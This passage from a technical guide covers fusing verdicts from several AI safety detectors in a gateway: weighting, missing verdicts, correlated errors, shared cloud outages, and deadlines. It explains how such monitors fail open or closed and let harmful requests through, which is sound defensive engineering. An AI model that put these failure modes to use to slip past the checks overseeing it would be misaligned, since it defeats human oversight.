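The operator still has to choose the probability at which the gateway blocks. If letting a harmful item through is L times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the gateway should block when the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + L). The threshold is 4.8% for L = 20 and 16.7% for L = 5.

When all three detectors answer, both thresholds give the 2-of-3 rule, since two flags always put the probability above 60% and a single flag never puts it above 0.5%. When C returns no verdict, one flag from A or B is enough to block with L = 20, but the gateway needs both with L = 5. The switch happens at an L of about 11 or 12, which fits the earlier trade-off of about 11 wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request stopped. Once the operator sets L, the formula determines whether the missing vote should work like a flag or a pass. If C's missing verdict multiplies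 the odds by 5, one flag is enough at either value of L.

Some operators may not want to assign a number to how bad each kind of error is. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson rule, which catches as many targets as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. An operator could allow, say, one wrongful block per 1,000 harmless requests and choose the threshold that reaches this limit.

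#### What the rule assumes

The additive rule is optimal only if the detectors' rates are known and their errors are independent of each other among harmful items and among harmless ones. When detectors make the same mistakes, the sum counts the same evidence more than once. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to such cases, but the extended rule requires the correlations within every pair and larger group of detectors.

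The detectors also have to look for the same kind of harm, as in a majority vote. Operators who use specialist detectors need separate rates and a separate sum for each category of harm.

An operator can include numerical scores in the sum without assuming anything about the vendor's scale. If a service gives severity 4 to 20% of the operator's harmful test items and 1% of the harmless ones, a severity of 4 adds ln(20%/1%) = ln(20) ≈ 3.0. LLaDA-Guard's raw score is already an estimated log-likelihood ratio, but an operator should still check it against labelled traffic.

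### A weight can change sign on different traffic

Lan and colleagues tested several detectors on 47,611 inputs. At the default cut-off of 0.5, their results imply these weights:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | A flag adds | A pass adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 1.85 | −1.63 |
| Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe | 35.1% | 4.8% | 1.99 | −0.38 |
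| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 6.8% | 10.0% | −0.39 | 0.03 |

On this test set, a flag from Prompt Guard 2 was slight evidence that an input was harmless. The test set was unusual because most attacks were instructions hidden in outside content, and many of the harmless inputs were deliberately confusing.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) reports a different result for Prompt Guard. The test used 770 harmless prompts from chatbots run by Singapore's public service and 159 automatically generated attacks on such chatbots. Prompt Guard caught 15.7% of the attacks, and its precision (the share of flags that were correct) implies that it flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. A flag would therefore add about 1.2 to the log-odds that a prompt is an attack. An operator who applied this weight to traffic like Lan and colleagues' would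 raise the estimated risk after a flag when they should lower it.

Small test sets make weights uncertain too. In Le and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 caught 78.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged about three harmless prompts, so its flag would have a weight of 5.3. But with so few false alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2 to 6.9. With no false alarms, the formula would have given an infinite weight, and one flag would have outweighed any number of passes. Adding half an item to each count before calculating the rates prevents infinite weights.

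Some published figures need checking before anyone bases weights on them. The precision and recall that Le and colleagues report for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails imply that it flagged about 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. A configuration or reporting error seems more likely than a detector that flags harmless prompts more often than attacks.

Operators often lack the labels to measure each detector's error rates. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* estimates them by treating the combined decision as the correct answer. This can work if the combined decision is usually right, but it can't reveal errors that most of the detectors share, so a sample labelled by people is safer.

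### What goes wrong when the gateway rescales the weights

Suppose each detector reports 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and the gateway takes a weighted average. When a detector is missing, a programmer may divide by the total weight of the detectors that answered, so that the weights still add up to 1. The average then stays between 0 and 1 but no longer reflects how much evidence there is:

| Verdicts received | Rescaled average | Probability of harm |
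|---|---|---|
| Flags from A, B and C | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| A flag from B only | 1.0 | 45% |
| A flag from A only | 1.0 | 31% |
| A flag from C only | 1.0 | 16% |

Averaging only the verdicts that arrive treats one detector's verdict as if all three detectors had agreed. If an outage leaves only C and it flags a request, the gateway would act on a 16% risk as if it were close to 100%. A lone pass from C also gives an average of 0, although the probability of harm is about 50 times as high as when all three detectors pass the request.

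Rescaling the log-likelihood terms is no better. If only C returns a verdict and the gateway triples C's term to make up for the two missing ones, a flag adds 8.83 instead of 2.94. The estimated probability is then 98.6% instead of 16%, as if three independent detectors like C had all flagged the item.

Leaving the weights unchanged causes the opposite error if the gateway adds raw scores, because a missing score counts as 0, the same as a verdict of completely safe. In one of Le and colleagues' worked examples, two models have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the system reports an attack when the weighted sum exceeds 0.8. If either model is missing, the sum can't exceed 0.6, so the system would release everything.

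In the running example, changing a verdict from pass to flag raises the log-odds by 6.1 for A, 6.0 for B and 5.9 for C. These numbers are almost equal, so a simple vote makes the same decisions as the full formula when all three detectors answer. The error arises when C is silent, because starting a vote at zero flags is equivalent to starting from three passes, and C's pass is worth −2.94. The gateway has to remove that −2.94. A sum of log-likelihood ratios leaves it out automatically, because zero in that sum means "no evidence" rather than "safe".

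### Filling in the missing verdict or using a separate model

Another approach is to guess the missing value, which statisticians call imputation. Clipper, a research system for serving predictions, does this for predictions that arrive too late. The guess can do harm if the gateway treats it as a real verdict.

Suppose again that A flags an item, B passes it and C returns no verdict. C passes about 94% of all traffic, so its average contribution to the log-odds is −2.60. If the gateway fills in this average, the estimated probability of harm falls from 8.4% to 0.7%. If it instead predicts C's verdict from the other two, the most likely verdict is a pass, and filling that in gives 0.5%. Both methods lower the estimate without any evidence from C that the item is safe.

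The gateway can avoid this by averaging over both verdicts C might have returned. For items that A flags and B passes, C flags 12.6% and passes 87.4%. The average probability of harm is 12.6% × 64% + 87.4% × 0.5% = 8.4%, the same as leaving C out. Under the additive rule, careful imputation therefore has no advantage over dropping C's term.

The choice matters more when the operator trains a model, such as a logistic regression, to combine the verdicts, because each detector's weight then depends on the other detectors. If the ensemble contains C and a near-copy of C, training may split the evidence equally between them, so that a flag from either counts for about 1.47. When the copy fails, C's flag should count for the full 2.94, but the trained model still gives it 1.47. A separate model trained without the copy gives C's flag its full weight.

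*Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compared imputation with such separate models, which it calls reduced models. The experiments mainly used classification trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the input. Reduced models were consistently more accurate than the two common forms of imputation, sometimes by a large margin. Their disadvantage is that every pattern of missing inputs needs its own model, so the paper also tested hybrids that use reduced models for some patterns and imputation for the rest. These hybrids beat imputation alone even when the operator stored few models.

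A gateway with three detectors has to store only four models to cover 99.95% of requests in the running example, one for complete sets of verdicts and one for each case where a single detector is missing. If C's verdicts go missing for reasons unrelated to content, the operator doesn't have to wait for failures and can take items with all three verdicts, hide C's and train on the other two. Otherwise, the training data needs real failures, separated by cause.

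### When does adding a detector help?

Le and colleagues provide an unusually complete example of separate weights for each group of detectors, although they didn't set out to study missing verdicts. They gave five general-purpose language models the same instructions for judging a prompt. Each model had to remove any fictional or academic framing, classify the request, criticise its own draft verdict and then decide. Le and colleagues converted each final answer into a score from 0 ("safe" with high confidence) to 1.0 ("attack" with high confidence) in steps of 0.2.

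They combined judges by adding the weighted scores and comparing the total with a threshold. For each combination of two, three or four judges, they searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the best F1 on four-fifths of the prompts, then tested the result on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every prompt had been used for testing.

Combining judges often made the results worse:

| Size of group | Combinations tested | Better than the best smaller group within it | Largest gain in F1 | Largest loss in F1 |
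|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10 | 4 | 0.0239 | 0.0278 |
| Three judges | 10 | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0160 |
| Four judges | 5 | 0 | None | 0.0132 |

The best single judge, GPT-5.1, scored 0.8800, and the best group of three scored 0.9014. With only 159 attacks, a difference of 0.02 amounts to roughly seven prompts, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the groups may be due to chance. Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals. Overfitting is another plausible cause, since adding judges means fitting more weights to the same few attacks. Which judges were combined mattered more than how well each scored alone. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the lowest-scoring of the five judges, slightly improved GPT-5.1's result, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash made it worse.

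Because each smaller group has its own weights, the results also show what happens when a judge drops out and the gateway switches to weights tuned for the others:

| Judges that answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9014 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.8964 |
| GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8869 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8860 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.8800 |
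| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8630 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8629 |

Losing one judge lowers F1 by at most 0.015. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the slowest, at 5.9 seconds on average, so a five-second limit would often remove it. Its absence would lower F1 by only 0.005 if the gateway switched weights. In a group of four, losing a judge can raise F1. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to the best group of three lowered F1 to 0.8884, so an outage of that judge would raise it by 0.013.

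These small losses depend on tuned weights being ready for each group of judges. The study kept every judge's predictions and never simulated a failure, so it doesn't measure what happens when a gateway keeps the old weights or rescales them after a judge fails. The team runs a single judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in its live service, where it takes about 1.5 seconds. The team suggests the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling data offline, where speed matters less.

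### Learning the weights while detectors come and go

Detectors and traffic change, so an operator may want the gateway to keep adjusting its weights as labelled results arrive. Each adjustment needs a rule for detectors that didn't answer. *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize* (Freund et al., 1997) studied this problem for "sleeping" experts, which make predictions on only some rounds.

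Suppose each detector gives a probability of harm and starts with an equal weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each item, the gateway averages the probabilities from the detectors that answered, using their weights divided by their combined weight. When the correct label arrives, it updates each detector:

- If the detector answered: new weight = old weight × (probability the detector gave to the correct label) ÷ (probability the average gave to it).
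- If the detector was silent: new weight = old weight.

For example, suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C returns no verdict. A gives an 80% probability of harm and B gives 40%, so their weighted average is (0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%) ÷ 0.8 = 65%. If the item turns out to be harmful, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 80 ÷ 65 = 0.615 and B's falls to 0.3 × 40 ÷ 65 = 0.185. Their weights still total 0.8, and C's stays at 0.2.

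The guarantee uses log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%. On the items that any one of the K detectors answered, the gateway's total loss exceeds that detector's by at most ln K. For three detectors that limit is 1.1, however many items they check. This is because every update multiplies the detector's weight by e raised to the gateway's loss minus the detector's own, and a weight that starts at 1 ÷ K can't grow beyond 1.

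The gateway does rescale weights here, but it averages complete probabilities, so a lone estimate of 16% stays at 16%. However, an average can never be higher than the highest estimate in it. A flag from A alone means a 31% chance of harm and a flag from B alone means 45%, so their average is below 45%, although two independent flags together mean 97%. The gateway is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single detector, but not to make full use of agreement between detectors. An operator can keep the guarantee and also use that agreement by adding the log-likelihood formula to the list of experts as one more predictor.

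NVIDIA's AEGIS (Ghosh et al.) was an early attempt to apply online learning to safety classifiers. For each item, it picks one detector with probability proportional to that detector's weight and uses its verdict. After feedback, it multiplies every detector's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss measures the detector's error and η sets the learning rate. Over T items with K detectors, the expected total loss exceeds that of the best single detector by an amount that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to √(T log K). For three detectors and 10,000 items, that square root is about 105, or roughly 1% of the items.

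Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on prompts from OpenAI's moderation data, one at a time, with GPT-4 providing the feedback. The system's results approached those of the best detector. The basic version was slow to switch when a different detector became the best, but a version with added randomness switched more easily. Since running every detector and labelling every item would be expensive, they propose short learning phases followed by much longer phases in which only the current best detector runs.

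AEGIS assumes that every detector answers during the learning phase, and its update has no rule for missing verdicts. If an operator recorded a loss of 1 for each missing verdict, then at the learning speed in the basic test (η = 0.05), an outage lasting 100 items would divide the detector's weight by 148. The detector would return with almost no influence, though its accuracy hadn't changed. If the operator recorded a loss of 0 instead, the detector would gain weight relative to the others whenever they made an error, and one that never answered would end up with the highest weight. The sleeping-experts update avoids both problems. During the long phases, AEGIS also has no second verdict to use if its chosen detector fails.

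The loss has to reflect how rare harm is. In the running example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and A makes 208 errors, B makes 119 and C makes 500. A detector that passes everything makes only 100, so a system that counted all errors equally would learn to give it the most weight. If each missed harmful request counts as much as 20 wrongful blocks, A has the lowest loss, at 398, followed by B at 499, C at 595 and the detector that passes everything at 2,000.

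## How often do several detectors fail together?

The quorum figures and weights so far are based on the assumption that detectors fail independently, but detectors can fail together in two ways. They can misjudge the same item, either because they were trained similarly or because the item is hard for any detector to classify. For example, A and B might both pass a threat because it is written as a story. Detectors that share machines, networks or accounts can also return no verdict at the same time, as when an outage at one cloud provider stops both B and C. Moving a detector to another cloud makes simultaneous missing verdicts less likely but does not correct its wrong verdicts.

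Shared errors weaken the vote even when every classifier returns a verdict. In the running example, A misses 10% of harmful items and B misses 20%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 2%. Suppose instead that B's 20% includes half of the items that A misses, so both miss 5%. If C's errors are still unrelated to theirs, the 2-of-3 rule catches 94.0% of harmful items instead of 96.7%. If C returns no verdict and a flag from either A or B is enough to block, the same overlap lowers the catch rate from 98% to 95%.

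### Separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions that students at two American universities wrote separately.

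The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. On 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed on two of those inputs.

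In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the failures to individual faults. They attributed the overlap partly to programmers struggling with the same parts of the problem and partly to special cases in the input. They concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent the overlap.

The experiment covered one small program written by students, and supporters of N-version programming criticized it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that some of these critics had described the work inaccurately. Voting can still help despite the result. A later study of the same question, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, found that the benefit of redundancy depends on how far faults show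 up as independent failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have since made extra versions cheap to write. An operator can create extra judges just as cheaply by rewording a prompt, but judges that share a model will probably share most of its blind spots.

Independence is easier to check in detectors than in life-critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the tiny failure rates such software requires, but detectors fail far more often. Out of 500 labelled harmful items, A and B would both miss about 10 if their failures were independent, and about 25 with the overlap in the example above.

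### Language models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a résumé-rating task. When two models were both wrong on a question from one of the leaderboards, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so replacing a weak detector with a better one may make an ensemble less varied.

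These percentages don't carry over directly to detectors. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can still choose different answers, but a detector has only one possible wrong answer for each item, so two wrong detectors always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same item.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the study defines an error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the same outcome is subtracted from both models' probabilities, their errors would correlate even if the models had nothing in common. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who picked their probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would reach a correlation of 0.75. An operator can avoid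 this problem by counting shared errors separately among harmful and harmless items.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested safety judges directly. They took 5,000 prompts, ranging from harmless requests to attempts to defeat safety training, and had five models answer them. Six small judges from different model families then rated each answer as harmful or safe. Chen and colleagues tried all 20 ways of choosing three judges from the six, with a 2-of-3 vote, and compared the results with a vote among three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for mixed judges in this table are medians over the 20 groups:

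| Model that wrote the answers | Catch rate, mixed judges | Catch rate, three copies | False-alarm rate, mixed judges | False-alarm rate, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the arrangement with fewer false alarms also caught fewer harmful answers. Chen and colleagues think the better precision on the two GLM models reflects more than extra caution, but the catch rate fell there too. Much of the difference could come from how strict the judges were. Still, individual cases show that mixing different judges can help. When phi-4 wrote a story in which girls humiliate a boy, all three copies of Llama passed it, while the Qwen and Gemma judges in a mixed group flagged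 it.

The comparison does not settle whether variety helps. Only Llama had a same-model group, so the results mix the effect of variety with Llama's own strengths and weaknesses. One larger model supplied the reference labels. A second model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but the first had labelled only nine of those harmful. Chen and colleagues also counted malformed replies as safe, which can understate a judge's catch rate.

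### What different vendors have in common

On June 12, 2025, a fault in one program disrupted Google Cloud in every region. The program, Service Control, checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, Google had added a quota check two weeks earlier that couldn't handle blank fields. When a policy with blank fields entered the database, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40, but one large region, us-central-1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A backup detector in another Google region would have failed at the same time as the first.

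Google's status page also failed, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. An operator that runs its alarms on the same cloud as its detectors may get no alert if an outage stops both.

The damage spread to Cloudflare, which some customers might have chosen as an alternative. Cloudflare runs AI models for its customers (Workers AI) and offers a gateway for calls to other companies' models (AI Gateway). Both depend on Workers KV, a storage service that relied partly on an outside cloud provider. The headline of CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* indicates that the provider was Google Cloud. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that Cloudflare's outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, that every request to Workers AI failed during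 it, and that errors at AI Gateway peaked at 97% of requests.

An operator with one detector on Google Cloud and another on Workers AI could have lost both, even though they ran on different vendors. An operator that sent all its calls through AI Gateway could have lost nearly every verdict at the peak, including those from detectors that were working normally.

### How a broken detector produced a score that looked real

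On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare's bot detector, Bot Management, failed and disrupted much of the company's network. The detector estimates whether a person or a program sent each web request. It loads a new list of features (the traits its model uses) every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this list with duplicates, which pushed it past the software's limit of 200 features (Cloudflare, 2025).

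Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic. The newer version crashed and returned errors. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0. Customers with rules that blocked bots would have seen many false positives, while those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

Real scores run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Cloudflare's *Bot score* lists 0 as "Not computed", so the documentation did distinguish a missing verdict from a real one. But a rule that blocks every score below 30 matches 0 too:

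```text
score < 30                   also matches 0, "not computed"
score >= 1 and score < 30    matches only real scores
```

In the earlier example, a missing risk score defaulted to 0, which made an unchecked item look perfectly safe. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score indicates a bot, so the same default made every visitor look like one. A gateway that replaces missing scores with 0 can therefore fail open for one vendor and closed for another.

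Checking for 0 doesn't catch every fault of this kind. On December 3, 2025, the bot detector incorrectly gave requests a score of 1, and customers again had more traffic blocked, according to IsDown's *Bot Management Issues* (2025). Since 1 is a valid score, a rule can't distinguish the fault from a real verdict on a single request. A sudden jump in the share of requests scored 1 would reveal it.

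The November fault was also hard to recognise because it came and went. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the network might receive a good list or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a report from May 2026, when the detector can't read its list, the system now keeps the previous one and fails open only if it has none. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually, so that a bad one should reach little traffic before the system withdraws it. An operator can apply the same idea by never updating two detectors at once.

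### Outages of moderation services in 2026

Some outages stop only the safety check. On April 6, 2026, a configuration change at AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, stopped its Content Safety feature for almost two hours. Every recorded-audio transcription job that used the feature failed, according to AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026). On April 23, OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier, became slow and returned errors until OpenAI added capacity. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) lists the resolution 73 minutes after the first notice. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records an earlier period of raised error rates that lasted about 36 hours.

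Other faults affect a classifier and a judge together. Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026) reports that on March 5, 2026, OpenAI's moderation service degraded at the same time as Responses and Chat Completions, two interfaces to its language models. An ensemble that used OpenAI's classifier and an OpenAI model as a judge could have lost verdicts from both.

Azure (2026) describes two shared failures on May 29. In the first, the service that distributes requests for Azure OpenAI ran short of memory, and a surge of retries later overloaded it again. Requests failed intermittently across several models and regions for more than seven hours. The second began with lightning near Microsoft's West US 2 region. The region has three availability zones, which are groups of data centres that Microsoft generally isolates from one another. The backup generators worked, but parts of the cooling system locked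 themselves off in more than one zone, and overheating shut down equipment in all three.

Even separate vendors can fail at once. On April 16, 2026, a regional Azure OpenAI outage coincided with rate limiting on the Claude API, and *Degraded AI features* (Wolfia, 2026) reports about 45 minutes of trouble for Wolfia's users. The overlap may have been chance, or requests diverted from Azure may have used up the allowance for Claude.

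A detector's clean incident record offers only limited reassurance. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists no recent incidents for Model Armor, but it does list a six-hour fault on October 19, 2026 that affected dozens of services in the europe-west2 region. One of them was Cloud Run, where an operator might host its own detector.

### The common-cause calculation

Safety engineers call one event that disables several components a common-cause failure. They often estimate its effect with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also stops the others. For two similar components that each fail with probability Q:

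P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. If Q is 1% and β is 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1% and coincidence less than 0.01%.

The calculation also works for detectors with different failure rates. B is silent on 1% of requests and C on 3%, so if they failed independently, both would be silent on 0.03%. Suppose instead that a tenth of B's silences come from a cause that also stops C. That shared cause silences both on 0.1% of requests. The remaining silences, 0.9% for B and 2.9% for C, still coincide by chance on about 0.026%. The total is about 0.126%, or 126 requests per 100,000 instead of 30.

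If A still fails independently, about 145 requests per 100,000 now fall short of a quorum of two, up from 50. The number with at least one missing verdict drops slightly, from 4,450 to about 4,350, because more of the missing verdicts fall on the same requests. An operator who watches only that total would miss the rise in requests without a quorum.

Detectors fail together much more often when a single cause affects all of them. If A, B and C failed independently, all three would return no verdict on 0.15 requests per 100,000. If they share a network connection that fails on 0.05% of requests, the figure is at least 50 per 100,000, and adding more detectors behind that connection can't bring it below 50.

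Averages also don't show when failures happen. A shared cause that is active 0.1% of the time may produce a single outage of almost nine hours a year, during which neither B nor C returns a verdict on any request. An outage of 2 hours and 40 minutes, the longest recovery time Google reported for us-central-1, lasts 0.03% of a year. That is the same share of requests on which both B and C would return no verdict if they failed independently.

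An operator can estimate β from the gateway's log. In the example, C is silent on 12.6% of the requests on which B is silent, compared with 3% of all requests. The estimate is (12.6% − 3%) ÷ (100% − 3%) = 9.9%, close to the true value of 10%. But a month without an outage would give an estimate near zero, however many requests the log contains, because its reliability depends on the number of outages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) observes that a common dependency "becomes visible only during failures". An operator therefore also needs to list the detectors' dependencies in advance:

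| What the detectors share | What one fault can do | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Silence every detector hosted there | Another provider; another region of the same provider helps only with local faults |
| Network provider | Cut off every detector reached through it | A second route, or a detector that needs no network |
| Base model | Cause the same errors, and silence several products if they call the same hosted copy | A different model family and different training data |
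| Identity service or account | Reject every call made with the same credentials | Separate accounts, keys and quotas |
| Gateway | Lose every verdict | A second gateway; extra detectors don't help |

### Why a small local detector may add more than another vendor

A second vendor's model on the same cloud may correct some of the first model's errors, but it shares the cloud's outages. A copy of the first model on another cloud can keep running during those outages, but it makes the same errors. A small classifier on the gateway's own machine can help with both problems if it was trained on different data.

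It also needs no network connection, vendor account or remote region to return a verdict. It does depend on the gateway's machine, but if that machine fails, the gateway can't release anything, so harmful items don't get through unless the application can bypass the gateway.

Suppose the operator can add one detector to A, B and C under the any-of rule. The choice is between a hosted service that catches 90% of harmful items and a local classifier that catches only 70%. An outage silences all the hosted detectors on 0.1% of requests, and the gateway releases any item for which it has no verdict. Assume too that the detectors' errors are independent and that nothing else causes silences. Among 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the expected numbers of missed harmful requests are:

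| Fourth detector | Missed in normal operation | Missed during the outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hosted, catches 90% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Local, catches 70% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weaker detector prevents more misses because it still returns a verdict when the others don't. Its advantage shrinks as the shared outage becomes rarer, and disappears when the outage affects less than about 0.03% of requests. Under an any-of rule, it also adds its own false alarms to every request, as the hosted service would.

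The local classifier's errors may also overlap with those of the other detectors. If the operator trained it on labels from the model behind C, it will tend to repeat C's mistakes. Labels from people who reviewed the operator's own traffic are better. A fixed rule, such as a pattern that matches leaked passwords, misses different things than a language model does, though it covers much less.

A detector can run locally and still depend on a remote service, for example to download its model or check a licence when it starts. To find these dependencies, the operator can restart a test copy of the gateway without an internet connection and see which verdicts still arrive.

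## How long should the system wait, and should it retry?

The longer the gateway waits for its detectors, the fewer verdicts it loses, but the longer the user waits too.

A gateway that waits for every detector is as slow as the slowest one. Suppose it calls five detectors at once, and each exceeds the deadline on 1% of requests. If the delays are independent, all five finish in time on 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of requests, so 4.9% have at least one late call. Reducing that to 1% would require each detector to meet the deadline on 99.8% of requests.

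Slow replies become a bigger problem as the number of calls grows. One Google service sends each request to a very large number of servers. A single server replies within 10 milliseconds 99% of the time, but collecting every reply can take 140 milliseconds. Waiting for only the fastest 95% of replies takes 70 milliseconds, so the slowest 5% account for half the wait. A gateway with a few detectors can also save time by deciding before every detector has voted, if the missing votes can't change the result.

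Detectors differ widely in speed even when nothing delays them. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, timed their own small classifier and three larger ones on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics chip:

| Detector | Parameters | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 43 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 ms | 186 ms | 314 ms |
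| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 ms | 455 ms | 486 ms |

ShieldGemma is the largest model, but it is faster than Qwen3Guard because it generates only a yes or no, while Qwen3Guard writes out structured text. With a 300-millisecond deadline, ShieldGemma would answer in time on a 512-token text but not on a 1,024-token one, so longer items would be judged without its vote.

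Published timings like these are a poor basis for a deadline because they don't show how slow the slowest calls are. Artificial Analysis also reports averages. It sent one request at a time, discarded 20 warm-up requests, and timed most models on the machine that ran them, which leaves out network delays and queues. Under load, detectors often process items in batches, which adds delay. The larger Qwen3Guard handled 2.5 texts a second one at a time, or about 0.4 seconds each. In batches of 16 it handled 19 texts a second, but each batch took about 0.8 seconds. An operator should set the deadline from the gateway's own log, based on how long the slowest 1% of calls take at the busiest time of day.

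### Sending a second copy of a slow request

If an operator runs several copies of a detector, the gateway can use hedged requests. When one copy is slow, the gateway sends the same item to another and takes whichever verdict arrives first. If it waits until 95% of calls would normally have finished before making the second call, it adds only about 5% more requests. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, hedging after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added 2% more requests.

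Hedging helps only when the server, rather than the item, causes the delay. Suppose C times out at a one-second deadline on 3% of requests and has no other missing verdicts. The gateway calls a second copy of C after 400 milliseconds, and that copy normally answers 96% of requests within the remaining 600 milliseconds. If busy servers cause all the timeouts, the share of missing verdicts falls to 3% × 4% = 0.12%. If long or difficult items cause a third of them, the second copy is slow on those items too, and the share stays above 1%.

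With a hosted detector, the vendor chooses which server handles the second call, and both calls usually count toward the same bill and quota. Two calls to a language-model judge can also return different verdicts. If the judge writes a longer reply when it flags an item, a pass tends to arrive sooner than a flag, so taking the first reply favours passes.

### Clipper answers at the deadline with what it has

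*Clipper* (2016) describes a system that combines predictions from several models and always answers on time. Its designers considered a late prediction worse than an inaccurate one. The system works in four steps:

1. Clipper sends the query to every model and starts a timer, set to 20 milliseconds in the tests.
2. At the deadline, it takes the predictions that have arrived and substitutes an average value for each missing one.
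3. It combines them into one prediction, using a weighted average.
4. It reports a confidence score, which is the share of models that agree with the final prediction. The application can take a default action if the score is too low.

Clipper's designers tested the deadline on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with ensembles of increasing size. When Clipper waited for every model, the slowest 1% of queries took far longer than 20 milliseconds, even with small ensembles. With the deadline, most predictions arrived in time, and losing the predictions of a few models reduced accuracy only slightly.

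Agreement between models was a useful sign of accuracy. In a separate test with five image classifiers, the combined prediction was wrong on 2.4% of the images on which all five agreed and on 12.6% of the rest. But the share of models that agree is a crude measure when some models return no verdict. Suppose A and B flag an item, and the gateway divides the number of flags by three. In the running example, the probability of harm is 66% if C passes the item and 97% if C returns no verdict, but the score is 67% either way.

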